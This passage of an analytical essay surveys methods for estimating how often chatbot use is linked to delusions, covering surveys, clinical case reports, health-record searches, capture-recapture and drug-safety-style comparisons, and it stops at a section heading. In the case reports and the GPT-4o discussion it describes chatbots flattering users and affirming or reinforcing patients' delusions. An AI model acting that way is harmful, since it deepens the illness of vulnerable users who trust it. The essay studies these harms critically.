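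Researchers surveying people about delusions have to be careful when choosing questions that screen out respondents who claim impossible experiences. A man who sincerely believes that an AI has taken him into space might say he has visited the space station, and the researchers would then exclude the kind of person they were looking for. Questions about an invented chatbot or a defunct government agency would be safer.

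Researchers can also interview everyone who says yes. In a survey of 10,000 people with the error rates above, about 110 would say yes, and about 10 of them would have had the experience. Interviewing 110 people is feasible, and it also shows what they meant, which is especially important when the question is vague. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) mentions a survey in which 10 percent of users said that following ChatGPT's guidance had harmed them, which could refer to anything from a bad purchase to a suicide attempt.

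*Support for Violence in the U.S.* reports preliminary results from a September 2025 trial of this approach. Of 502 people, 73 (14.5 percent) said that citizens could sometimes be justified in using violence for political goals. An AI interviewer then asked what they had in mind. Many were thinking of cases such as the American Revolution or the French resistance to the Nazis. Only about 15 people, or 3 percent of the sample, meant the United States today.

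Interviews can influence people, however. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) describes an experiment in which explaining views to an AI interviewer seemed to make people slightly more polarised. It seems unwise to have a chatbot question someone who may believe that chatbots send them secret messages, so clinicians should probably do these interviews. Interviewing people who said "yes" also won't find those who wrongly said "no". If half of the people with a delusion don't recognise it as one, the survey will miss that half.

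### Probability panels

A probability panel recruits people at random, usually from a list of home addresses, so nobody can sign up just to collect rewards. In an earlier Pew comparison, 8 percent of opt-in respondents said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 1 to 2 percent in probability panels. This difference can reverse a survey's conclusion. According to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current events, an opt-in poll suggested that many young Americans denied the Holocaust, but very few did when Pew asked its own panel.

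Panels are too small to measure the rarest harms. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults about AI in February, including both chatbot users and non-users. If an experience affects one adult in 1,000, a sample of that size would include only about five people who have had it. In the tables for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), an asterisk replaces any share below 0.5 percent, so it could stand for up to 1.3 million American adults.

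Surveying the same people again a year later helps to separate stable beliefs from noise. Suppose again that 0.1 percent of people hold a lasting belief and that 1 percent falsely say yes in any one survey. If a different 2 percent are careless each time, only about 0.01 percent will falsely say yes twice, so about nine in ten of the people who say yes twice will be true cases. If the same 2 percent are careless every time, 0.5 percent will falsely say yes twice, five times as many as the true cases. Repeating the survey also helps little with a delusion that has passed by the second one.

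A panel's more important advantage is that it records what people believed before they began using chatbots heavily, which is the best survey evidence on reverse causation. The Life in America Survey, which is run from the University of California, Davis, and is not about AI, has used a panel to follow attitudes to political violence. *Life events and change in support for political violence* reports that 32.8 percent of respondents thought violence usually or always justified for at least one political objective in 2022, and 25.3 percent did in 2023. These levels may be much too high, because the survey asks about 17 objectives and somebody answering at random would very probably endorse at least one. In 2024, the researchers invited everyone from earlier rounds who was still in the panel to take part in a third round, described in *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for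 political violence* (Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues, 2025).

### Surveys of AI use and belief

A similar panel that tracked AI use alongside conspiracy or extremist beliefs would be very useful, but none seems to have been published yet. Most available surveys question each person only once. AInauten News' *Frequent AI chatbot users more likely to believe anti-vaccine myths, poll finds* (2026) summarises a poll of 2,480 American adults by KFF, a health policy organisation. People who often asked chatbots for health advice were more likely to believe, for example, that vaccines cause autism, even after adjustment for age, education, race and party. The poll can't show whether chatbots encouraged these beliefs or whether people who distrusted doctors turned to chatbots.

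Buck and Maheux (2026) conducted the most detailed survey of delusion-like experiences, reported in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. In July 2025 they surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 on Prolific, an opt-in platform. Of the 952 people in their final sample, 846 had used generative AI. A standard questionnaire placed 241 of these users at elevated risk of psychosis, though only a clinician could confirm that risk.

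| Statement | Agreed, low risk | Agreed, elevated risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me | 3.1% | 17.0% |
| I've discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI | 3.6% | 17.8% |
| AI communicates things to me that only I can understand | 7.6% | 25.3% |
| AI systems are at their core an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 14.7% | 30.7% |

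Buck and Maheux also report average scores on the whole 16-item scale, which were 26.4 for the low-risk group and 36.2 for the elevated-risk group, out of 80. From the averages alone, a reader could conclude only that most people disagreed with most statements. The shares are much more informative, but they aren't rates of delusion. For example, the last statement in the table is a political opinion that a healthy person could hold.

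Some of the agreement may also come from people who agree with everything. They would tend to be in the elevated-risk group, because the risk questionnaire also asks which symptoms people have had. Only 32 of the 241 people in that group agreed with the least popular statement, so 32 indiscriminate respondents would be enough to explain that result. However, Buck and Maheux removed 44 people who failed at least one of two attention checks, and indiscriminate agreement can't explain why some statements were twice as popular as others. Knowing how many people agreed with nearly all 16 statements would help, since these would be the most severe cases and the least careful respondents.

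People at elevated risk were also more likely to use AI several times a day (22 percent, compared with 10 percent), but a single survey can't show whether the elevated risk or the frequent use came first.

Experiments are less vulnerable to careless answers. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) recruited American adults through an opt-in platform after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk and randomly assigned some of them to discuss their theories about it with an AI. It included the vague question about political violence that Westwood and colleagues had criticised. Careless respondents would have inflated support about equally in every group, mostly making any difference between the groups look smaller.

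### Asking people about those they know

Network scale-up is a survey method in which respondents report on people they know. If 4,000 respondents each know 100 people well, the survey covers 400,000 people:

estimated prevalence = cases reported / (number of respondents × average number of people each one knows)

A harm that affects one person in 10,000 would then produce about 40 cases, whereas asking the 4,000 respondents about themselves would probably produce none. Careless answers would also distort the results much less. For an experience that affects 0.1 percent of people, the respondents would know about 400 true cases. If half of the careless 2 percent each invented a case, they would add 40 false ones. About one report in eleven would be false, compared with nine in ten when respondents report on themselves.

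Researchers can estimate how many people each respondent knows by asking how many they know in a group of known size. About 1.3 percent of Americans are called Michael, so someone who knows two Michaels probably knows about 150 people.

### The 2025 reader survey

In 2025, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander used this approach to estimate how common AI-associated delusions are among his blog's readers and people close to them. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports the results from 4,156 readers, who were asked whether anyone close to them had shown signs of "AI psychosis". "Close" covered the readers themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Readers did not know the subject before they started, so people with a story to tell had no special reason to take part.

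About 1.7 percent said yes, and they reported 77 cases in total. Alexander assumed that each reader had 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends, which gives 4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people, or about one case per 8,000 people. He thought chatbots had been popular for about a year, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

He then read the descriptions. Sixty-six were clear enough to classify, and six of those did not seem psychotic.

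| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Not previously psychotic, but had major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factors, and had adopted odd ideas but stayed mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factors, and seemed fully psychotic | 6 |

His strict estimate, which counts only the last row, is one in 100,000 per year. Among ChatGPT's weekly users, that would mean about 12,000 cases a year, compared with about 120,000 at the higher rate.

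The strict figure is based on only six people, so chance alone could make it half or twice as large. It also depends on what readers happened to mention, and they may not know about a friend's previous breakdown. And it leaves out everyone with a risk factor, although a chatbot could well have caused a breakdown that someone with PTSD would otherwise have avoided. Adding the 19 people in the second row would raise the estimate to about one in 19,000.

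Alexander tested the method by also asking about identical twins and people named Michael. The survey gave estimates of 0.3 and 1.2 percent, close to the known rates of 0.4 and 1.3 percent. This is good evidence that 150 was a sensible guess for the size of a reader's circle. But friends are less likely to know about a delusion than a name, because people often hide delusions. If friends hear about only one case in four, the true rate would be about one in 2,000. Alexander accepts this limit and describes his figure as an estimate of psychosis severe enough for friends to notice.

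He also thinks it unlikely that several readers reported the same person, because his readers live all over the world. Even if some did, the rate would stay about right and only become less precise, because two readers who share a circle of friends count the healthy friends twice as well as the sick one. Bias would be a more serious problem if people who spend all day with a chatbot have fewer friends than average, because fewer readers would know them and the estimate would be too low.

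Alexander notes that his readers use AI more than most people and are more open to strange ideas, but also understand AI better, and he guesses that these differences roughly cancel out. Their friends are probably more typical, though still richer and more interested in technology than the general public. The total of 623,400 includes friends who have never used a chatbot, so the rate among users should be higher. But ChatGPT had been available for nearly three years by the time of the survey, and if some cases were from earlier years, the yearly rate should be lower.

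Alexander offers the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which seems right. Careless answering cannot explain most of the yes answers, because nearly everyone who gave one could describe a case.

A larger survey could ask a probability panel the same question every year. It could also ask about a condition of known frequency that people tend to hide, such as schizophrenia. If respondents reported knowing only half as many people with schizophrenia as health statistics imply, researchers could double their estimate for AI-associated delusions. That correction could be too large, because people may be quicker to notice and mention a kind of breakdown they have read about in the news.

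## Counting cases in clinics and health records

A friend can report that somebody seemed deluded, but only a clinician can judge whether the person was psychotic. Clinicians can also ask about medicines, lost sleep and earlier illness, which may explain a breakdown better than chatbot use does.

### What one case can establish

One of the best-documented cases is the woman mentioned earlier, who believed that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes her as a 26-year-old medical professional who took medication for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and had no history of psychosis or mania. She began using GPT-4o when she was severely short of sleep after a long period on call, and asked it whether her brother had left an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another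 sleepless night questioning it further. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace her brother, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life" and that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that ChatGPT was testing her.

Her doctors had the chat logs, which most clinicians never see. Joseph Pierre, one of the psychiatrists, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the idea of talking to her brother arose only during the night of heavy use. The logs are good evidence of the order of events, but they aren't conclusive, because she could have begun to suspect it before she typed anything about it.

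When doctors suspect that a drug is causing symptoms, they check whether the symptoms stop when the patient comes off it and return when the patient restarts it. The woman's delusions followed a similar pattern with ChatGPT, but too much else changed at the same time to single out the chatbot. In hospital she received antipsychotic medication and a sleep aid, and her doctors withheld her stimulant, any of which could explain why her delusions went away. When they came back three months later, she was using ChatGPT again, but she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and slept little while travelling. She was now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports a coincidental role for chatbots, but they still conclude from the earlier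 logs that the chatbot helped to form her first delusions.

The case refutes the claim that AI-associated delusions occur only in people who have been psychotic before, but it can't show whether the patient would have become ill anyway. In an article from UCSF (2026), Karthik Sarma, who wrote the case report with Pierre and two other doctors, lists three possible links between heavy chatbot use and psychosis. The use could be a symptom, just as taking many showers is for one of his patients when becoming manic. It could bring on psychosis in someone not otherwise predisposed to it. Or it could make an illness that was already coming start sooner or become more severe.

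In other case reports, it is just as hard to separate the chatbot's effect from other possible causes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, but they attribute his psychosis to a substance. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl with a low-grade fever, total insomnia and delusions of grandeur. Her parents confiscated her phone, found thousands of messages, and told the doctors about the chatbot. If they hadn't looked, her medical record might never have mentioned AI.

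### Two searches of health records

Researchers can look for many cases at once by searching clinicians' existing notes. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) did this for the public psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. They searched the 10.7 million notes of all 53,974 patients who had at least one contact with these services between September 2022 and June 2025. The 22 search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants or misspellings of each that ChatGPT had suggested.

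The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers independently read the notes for signs that chatbot use might have contributed to a patient's symptoms, and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm. The main problem was delusions for 11 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six and an eating disorder for five. The other 16 fell into seven categories, including mania and obsessions, each with fewer than five patients. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from giving the exact numbers or describing the cases.

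The test was fairly easy to meet, since a patient who asked a chatbot about suicide methods could count whether or not the answer made any difference. Olsen and colleagues also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. The researchers say that the notes are not evidence of a causal effect and that the study can't provide a rate of harm, because nobody had systematically asked patients about chatbots.

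The second study, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, looked only at psychosis. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. After removing irrelevant matches, they had 73 patients, whom two raters sorted into three groups:

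- 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, which the study calls AI psychosis
- 28 whose delusions involved AI but whose records mentioned no chatbot use
- 17 whose chatbot use was neutral, such as looking for recipes

The raters agreed 86 percent of the time, and a third person settled their disagreements. If they had sorted patients at random in these proportions, they would have agreed about 35 percent of the time.

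| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 33 months | 40 months |
| Mental health patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Patients counted as cases | 38, with any kind of potential harm | 28, with worsened psychosis |
| Cases per 10,000 patients | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Danish cases with mainly delusions, per 10,000 patients | 2.0 | – |

The middle Vanderbilt group, with AI-themed delusions but no recorded use, is a useful comparison. People have long had delusions about radio and television, so some will have delusions about AI without ever using a chatbot. But "no recorded use" may only mean that nobody asked the patient. If everyone in that group had been using a chatbot that made them worse, the number of cases would double to 56.

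Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29 percent of those with AI-themed delusions and 18 percent of the neutral group. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in early psychosis turn to AI to explain what is happening to them. If so, the illness would lead to the chatbot use before the chatbot made the illness worse. The difference may also arise because clinicians ask more questions when a patient first becomes psychotic, or because the patients with AI psychosis used chatbots more, being younger than those with AI-themed delusions (a median of 27.5 years compared with 36.5).

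The researchers also classified the chatbot's role in each of the 28 cases. In 18 (64 percent), it was an "amplifier" that worsened existing symptoms. In six it was the object of the delusion, and in three it was a "catalyst" that brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person. One case fitted none of these roles. These labels depend on knowing when the first symptoms appeared, which is often unclear even to the patient.

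Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with about 16 expected at a constant rate. Bergson and colleagues point to that model's documented sycophancy but say that their design can't establish causation. ChatGPT use was also growing very fast over the same period, so cases could have risen even if no model was more harmful than another. The records mention ChatGPT in only 15 of the cases, and OpenAI had introduced GPT-5 before the search period ended, so some cases after May 2024 may not have involved GPT-4o.

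### Why these rates don't match rates from chat logs

OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Little can be concluded from comparing this estimate with the 0.013 percent reported by Bergson and colleagues, who write that their figure "converges with" it, or with the Danish share of 38 in 53,974, which is also 0.07 percent.

OpenAI's figure covers one week and includes symptoms from any cause. The record studies count patients over about three years, and only if a clinician's notes linked a chatbot to their symptoms. Their denominators include patients who have never used a chatbot, and leave out everyone who has never sought psychiatric care.

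The invented service with a million users shows how the two rates could match by accident. In a typical week, 500 users (0.05 percent) show signs of a delusion. The service makes 150 people ill in a year. Suppose 60 of them go to the same hospital and clinicians record the chatbot's role for ten. If the hospital treats 20,000 mental health patients that year, those ten are also 0.05 percent of its patients. If it treats only 5,000, because people with milder problems go elsewhere, the rate is 0.2 percent, although the same people have been harmed.

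The choice of denominator matters just as much within one study. Vanderbilt's 28 cases all had a psychotic disorder, but the 215,712 patients also include people treated for other conditions, such as insomnia and anxiety. If 5 percent of all the patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among that 5 percent would be about one in 385, compared with one in 7,700 among all patients.

### The dispute over unseen cases

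Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that there are probably far more cases that nobody wrote down. He also attributes part of the rise in Danish cases to greater awareness among staff, so the increase could partly reflect better recording.

To appear in a study of this kind, a case has to pass through several stages:

recorded cases = all cases × share who reach care × share whose chatbot use comes up × share whose notes contain a search term

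If 40 percent of 1,000 people reach care, chatbot use comes up in 30 percent of those cases, and half of the resulting notes contain a term on the list, the search finds 60 people.

There is good evidence that the third factor, whether chatbot use comes up, is small. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when asked, 30 percent of 812 new patients at a German psychotherapy clinic said they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. In Denmark, only 0.23 percent of patients had any mention of a chatbot in their notes. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 63 percent of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Even people in therapy may not mention it. *Exploring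 Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that 35 of 42 psychology students who had used chatbots in this way and had been in treatment had not told their therapist.

The Danish records probably missed a smaller share of harms than of chatbot users, because a doctor is much more likely to write about a chatbot when the patient thinks it is sending secret messages than when the patient asks it for breathing exercises. The German figure is about 130 times the Danish one, but multiplying the 38 cases by 130 would therefore probably overestimate the harms. It would give almost 5,000 patients, or 9 percent of everyone in the system. The German clinic also asked its patients later, from October 2025 to March 2026, when many more people were using chatbots.

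John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, interprets the low numbers differently. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, he says he expected a wave of patients after the first news reports, but it never came. He thinks AI very rarely triggers psychosis, and more often amplifies a delusion, helps develop it or is its subject. He also warns that press accounts may leave out medical details, such as a family history of schizophrenia.

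The two psychiatrists disagree less than it seems, since Østergaard is mostly concerned about people who are already ill or becoming ill. Torous's observation is strongest as evidence against the idea that chatbots cause psychosis in very many healthy people, because those people would fill hospital beds whether or not anyone asked about AI. It is weaker evidence against a rare harm. If one in 10,000 users became psychotic each year because of a chatbot, an area with a million users would have about two cases a week, spread over all its hospitals and clinics. The observation is weaker still as evidence against amplification, because a patient whose schizophrenia gets worse because of a chatbot looks like any other patient whose schizophrenia is getting worse.

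Individual clinicians' experiences vary widely. One Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. The record search found only about a dozen cases a year in the whole medical centre after May 2024. Either this psychologist saw more than half of them, which is possible for a specialist, or the search missed quite a few. The centre is probably not typical, since its clinicians began the search after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions.

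Surveys of clinicians don't establish how common these harms are. In the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, 15 percent of responding psychologists said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. But the association invited more than 22,000 psychologists and only 1,242 responded. If every invited psychologist with such patients responded, the share among all those invited would be less than 1 percent. The survey also doesn't measure the share of patients affected, because it counts a psychologist with one such patient the same as one with ten.

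A hospital could test Østergaard's view directly by asking 1,000 randomly chosen patients with psychosis in detail about chatbots, and searching the ordinary notes of another 1,000. If there were 30 cases in the interviews and three in the notes, the records would include about a tenth of the cases among people in care. Patients might still conceal their use, and the interviewer would have to judge whether it had made them worse.

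### Estimating the cases that appear on no list

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks. Epidemiologists use two lists of cases instead of two catches.

Suppose that a city's clinics know of 40 people with AI-associated delusions, a support group knows of 60, and six people are on both lists. The clinics have therefore seen six of the support group's 60 members, or 10 percent. If they have also seen 10 percent of all the other cases in the city, their 40 patients are a tenth of the total:

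estimated total = cases on the first list × cases on the second list / cases on both = 40 × 60 / 6 = 400

The two lists include 94 different people, so about 306 would be on neither. Because only six people appear on both lists, chance alone gives the estimated total a 95 percent range from about 200 to more than 1,000. Mistakes in matching names could also change the result. If the researchers failed to recognise three of the six shared cases, the estimated total would double to 800.

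The method assumes that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This probably isn't true for delusions. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, but only 200 of them have a relative who notices and looks for help. The clinics see 40 of those 200 and the support group independently hears about 60, so about 12 people (a fifth of the 60) are on both lists. The estimate is then 40 × 60 / 12 = 200, which leaves out the 800 unnoticed cases that the method was supposed to reveal.

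If people join a support group because they distrust psychiatrists, few will be on both the group's list and the clinics' list, and the estimate of total cases will be too high. Referrals from clinics to the group would make it too low. A third list, from emergency departments for example, would let researchers check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than expected. It still wouldn't reveal people who have no chance of appearing on any list.

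The lists must also cover the same place and period and use the same definition of a case. The Human Line Project's stories come from 31 countries, so comparing all of them with Vanderbilt's patients would show hardly any overlap, which would make the estimated total far too high.

### How drug regulators compare reports

Drug regulators have dealt with incomplete reporting for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them spontaneous reports of suspected side effects that nobody was systematically looking for. Regulators don't know how many cases go unreported, and often don't know exactly how many people took the drug. So they check whether a particular problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. A hypothetical register of chatbot reports could work the same way.

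| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 440 |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 2,400 |

reporting odds ratio = (60 / 440) / (100 / 2,400) ≈ 3.3

The odds that a report concerns delusions are 3.3 times as high for chatbot A as for the others, with a 95 percent range of 2.3 to 4.6. Regulators commonly treat a result as a signal if the lower end of this range is above 1 and there are at least a few reports. A signal is a statistical excess that justifies investigation but does not by itself prove harm.

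The ratio is useful for products as popular as chatbots because it does not rise just because a product has more users. If chatbot A had ten times as many users and received ten times as many reports of every kind, the ratio would stay the same. But publicity can distort it. If half of the 60 delusion reports arrived only because of a news story about chatbot A, the ratio without them would be 1.6. Complaints about something else can also hide a problem. If 1,500 people reported chatbot A for leaking private data, the ratio would fall to 0.74, and the chatbot would look safer than its competitors.

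The comparison also can't detect a harm that all chatbots share. If they all caused delusions at the same rate, the ratio for each would be about 1. To detect such a harm, regulators would need to compare chatbots with other products, such as social media or video games, or compare the total number of cases of delusions with the number expected without chatbots.

Researchers would struggle to fill in even the simple table above because they don't agree on what counts as a case. *The Parallel Consultation* calls AI-associated psychosis a descriptive term, not an established diagnosis. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (2026), 62 percent of those who answered called the phenomenon of "AI psychosis" misleading but concerning. Groups that use the same labels can also mean different things by them. Harvard Gazette describes an amplifier as a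 chatbot that worsens symptoms in people with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. At Vanderbilt, only 11 of the 28 patients were beyond their first episode, so at least seven of the 18 "amplifier" cases were people whom clinicians were seeing for psychosis for the first time.

Health records also lack detail about patients' exposure to AI. A report about a drug can give the dose and the dates, but *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* points out that a note such as "uses ChatGPT" gives a clinician very little information. It recommends recording how long the patient uses the chatbot each day, what for, and whether it has changed important beliefs or treatment decisions. To compare products, a register would also need the model version and the date of the first symptoms. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 lasted only days and had the same name as the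 versions before and after it, so a note that gave only the model's name wouldn't identify the update.

Clinicians worldwide also have no common database for reporting cases, and who should have to report them is a separate legal question. The nearest equivalent may be the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) records the entire Danish study as one incident. Its AI-generated summary presents worsening symptoms as a finding about 54,000 patients, without mentioning that only 38 had notes compatible with harm or that the researchers did not claim causation.

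Lists of cases in the medical literature have similar problems. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Case 21 is an expert commentary about unspecified patients and Case 22 is a literature review. The same patient can also appear in several accounts. The woman treated at UCSF is in her doctors' report, UCSF's article and Live Science, and apparently also in Becker's summary, which doesn't name the hospital. Someone counting published accounts could count her as four people.

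## Telling an effect of AI from coincidence, and noticing it early

Even a complete register of chatbot users who became psychotic would include many people who would have become ill anyway. At an illustrative rate of 25 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, a billion users would have 250,000 new cases a year, or about 4,800 a week, if AI had no effect on the rate. Nearly all of these people would have used a chatbot in the week before they fell ill, because they use one every week. If one in 1,000 of them told a journalist, newspapers could print 250 accurate stories a year about people who became psychotic after talking to a chatbot, even though chatbots had caused none of the cases.

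### How many cases to expect

To look for an effect, epidemiologists compare the observed number of cases with the number they would expect without the exposure:

expected cases = number of users × yearly rate in comparable non-users × years of observation

The illustrative rate is close to the best available estimate. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier studies and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (95 percent confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). At that rate, a billion users would have about 266,000 new cases a year, with a range from 220,000 to 317,000. A chatbot that made one user in 10,000 psychotic each year would add 100,000 cases, which is about the width of that range. If it affected one in 100,000, it would add 10,000 cases, too few to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimate.

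Even that range is too narrow, because rates vary widely from place to place. Jongsma, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, used comparable methods in 17 areas of Europe and Brazil and found an overall rate of 21.4 per 100,000, with 6.3 in Santiago, Spain, and 61.4 in southeast London. Rates also vary by data source. *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis* used two sets of primary care records, and the rate for men aged about 21 to 40 was 96 per 100,000 in one and 51 in the other.

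The expected number of cases also depends on users' ages. In the 17 areas, the rate at ages 18 to 24 was 61.0 per 100,000 for men and 27.0 for women, or about 44 for a group with equal numbers of each. Suppose that two-fifths of a chatbot's users are in this age group and that older users have a rate of 18. The expected rate is then 28.4 (0.4 × 44 + 0.6 × 18), or 284,000 cases among a billion users. An analyst who used the overall rate of 21.4 would expect only 214,000 cases and would wrongly attribute the other 70,000 to the chatbot.

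The adjustment also has to reflect changes in who uses the chatbot. OpenAI (2026) reports that people under 35 sent the largest share of ChatGPT messages in the first quarter of the year, but that the share from people over 35 was growing. If the average age of users is also rising, their rate of psychosis should fall slightly even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

These published rates cover people who reach a clinic with a first psychotic disorder. They exclude delusions that no doctor sees and all relapses, so they can't serve as a baseline for the claim that chatbots make an existing illness worse. Comparison with a worldwide rate is useful mainly as a check on alarming headlines. To detect an effect, researchers need to compare people in the same health system, over the same period, who differ in chatbot use.

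### Comparing people with themselves

Heavy users might still have more psychosis than light users of the same age in the same city, and reverse causation could explain the whole difference. In the 17-area study, the median patient had been psychotic for eight weeks before first contacting mental health services, and a quarter of patients for more than 35 weeks. An illness could therefore change how somebody uses a chatbot long before any record of the illness exists.

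Heavy users also differ from light users in loneliness, sleep, drug use and family history, much of which nobody has recorded. A self-controlled case series removes the differences that stay constant, because it includes only people who became ill and compares each person's heavy-use periods with the same person's other periods:

rate ratio = (cases in heavy-use weeks / number of heavy-use weeks) / (cases in other weeks / number of other weeks)

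Suppose 200 people each had a first psychotic episode during a year in which they used a chatbot heavily for 10 weeks and lightly or not at all for the other 42. If use made no difference, about 38 of the episodes would fall in heavy-use weeks. If 70 do, the rate of episodes in heavy-use weeks is about 2.3 times the rate in the other weeks, or (70 / 2,000) / (130 / 8,400). A family history of schizophrenia can't explain the difference, since each person's family history was the same in all 52 weeks.

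The design assumes that the illness does not influence the exposure. This is a safe assumption for many vaccines, but it is very likely false for chatbot use. The same 70 episodes would appear if the chatbot had no effect and 32 of the other 162 people started using it heavily because they were becoming ill. Use may also stop after an episode, when a hospital or a parent takes the phone away. The weeks that follow then count as light use without a first episode, even though a first episode was no longer possible, and this raises the ratio further.

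Researchers can reduce the problem by dating each episode from the first symptom in the logs instead of the hospital admission. They can also check whether the risk was already high in the weeks just before heavy use began. If it was, the illness probably came first. But if the first sign of an illness is staying up all night talking to a chatbot, no choice of dates will show whether the illness or the heavy use came first. The method also can't rule out other causes that change over time, such as a bereavement, or the lost sleep and stimulant use of the woman treated at UCSF.

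### Case-control studies with dated logs

A case-control study starts with people who have become ill and a comparison group who have not, then looks back at both groups' earlier use of AI. Dated logs are much better than memory for this, because people who have had a breakdown search their past for an explanation in a way that healthy people don't. The logs also let researchers exclude use in the last few months before the first symptom, when the illness might already have been driving it.

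Suppose that 40 of 200 patients, and 80 of 800 healthy users of the same age, sex and region, were heavy users six to twelve months before the patients' first symptoms. Then

odds ratio = (40 / 160) / (80 / 720) = 2.25

For a rare illness, this means that heavy users had roughly 2.25 times the risk. The calculation works only if use among the 800 people is typical of the population the patients came from, and with chatbots this is the assumption most likely to fail. As with any data donation, people who share their logs may differ from those who refuse. For example, if 20 percent of both patients and healthy people are heavy users, there is no link between heavy use and the illness. But if every patient shares their logs and healthy heavy users are only half as likely as other healthy people to do so, heavy users make up 11 percent of the comparison group, and the odds ratio is 2.

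A company could avoid this by computing one number, such as weekly hours, for every patient and every comparison user without anyone reading the text. It would still need to learn who had become ill, which requires consent or a secure link to health records. An early, undiagnosed illness can also last longer than any gap the researchers leave.

### Releases, outages and feature changes

Both designs struggle because users decide how much to use a chatbot. Companies decide when to change it, which creates natural experiments, in which an outside event changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health. If a new model reaches some regions months before others, researchers can compare the changes in each:

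estimated effect = change in regions with the new model − change in regions without it

If new cases rise from 25 to 31 per 100,000 a year in the regions that get the model early, and from 25 to 27 in those that get it late, the estimated effect of the model is 4 extra cases per 100,000 a year. This assumes that both sets of regions would have changed by the same amount without the new model. That assumption can easily be wrong if the company releases the model first where its customers are keenest, or where doctors have just read about "AI psychosis".

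Some useful dates already exist. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that in August the company reversed a decision to shut down GPT-4o after users protested that they had formed valuable relationships with it. No published study seems to have used either date to look for psychiatric harm.

The April update would be hard to study because it lasted only four days. At 25 cases per 100,000 a year, ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time would have had about 1,370 new cases in those four days even if the update had no effect. A health system with 1 percent of those users would expect about 14 cases and couldn't tell a rise to 18 from chance. Any extra cases would also have been spread over months, since patients typically take weeks to reach a clinic. The August reversal has a different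 weakness, because the most attached users could return to the old model and so chose their own exposure.

Outages are the cleanest natural experiments in one respect, since nobody chooses when they happen. But most are far too brief to prevent a delusion that takes weeks to grow, so they are better suited to studying harms that follow within hours, such as a sleepless night or an act of self-harm. Even then, researchers would be assuming that an outage only removes the chatbot, when a person who depends on it may panic and others will open a competitor's app.

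### What people would have done otherwise

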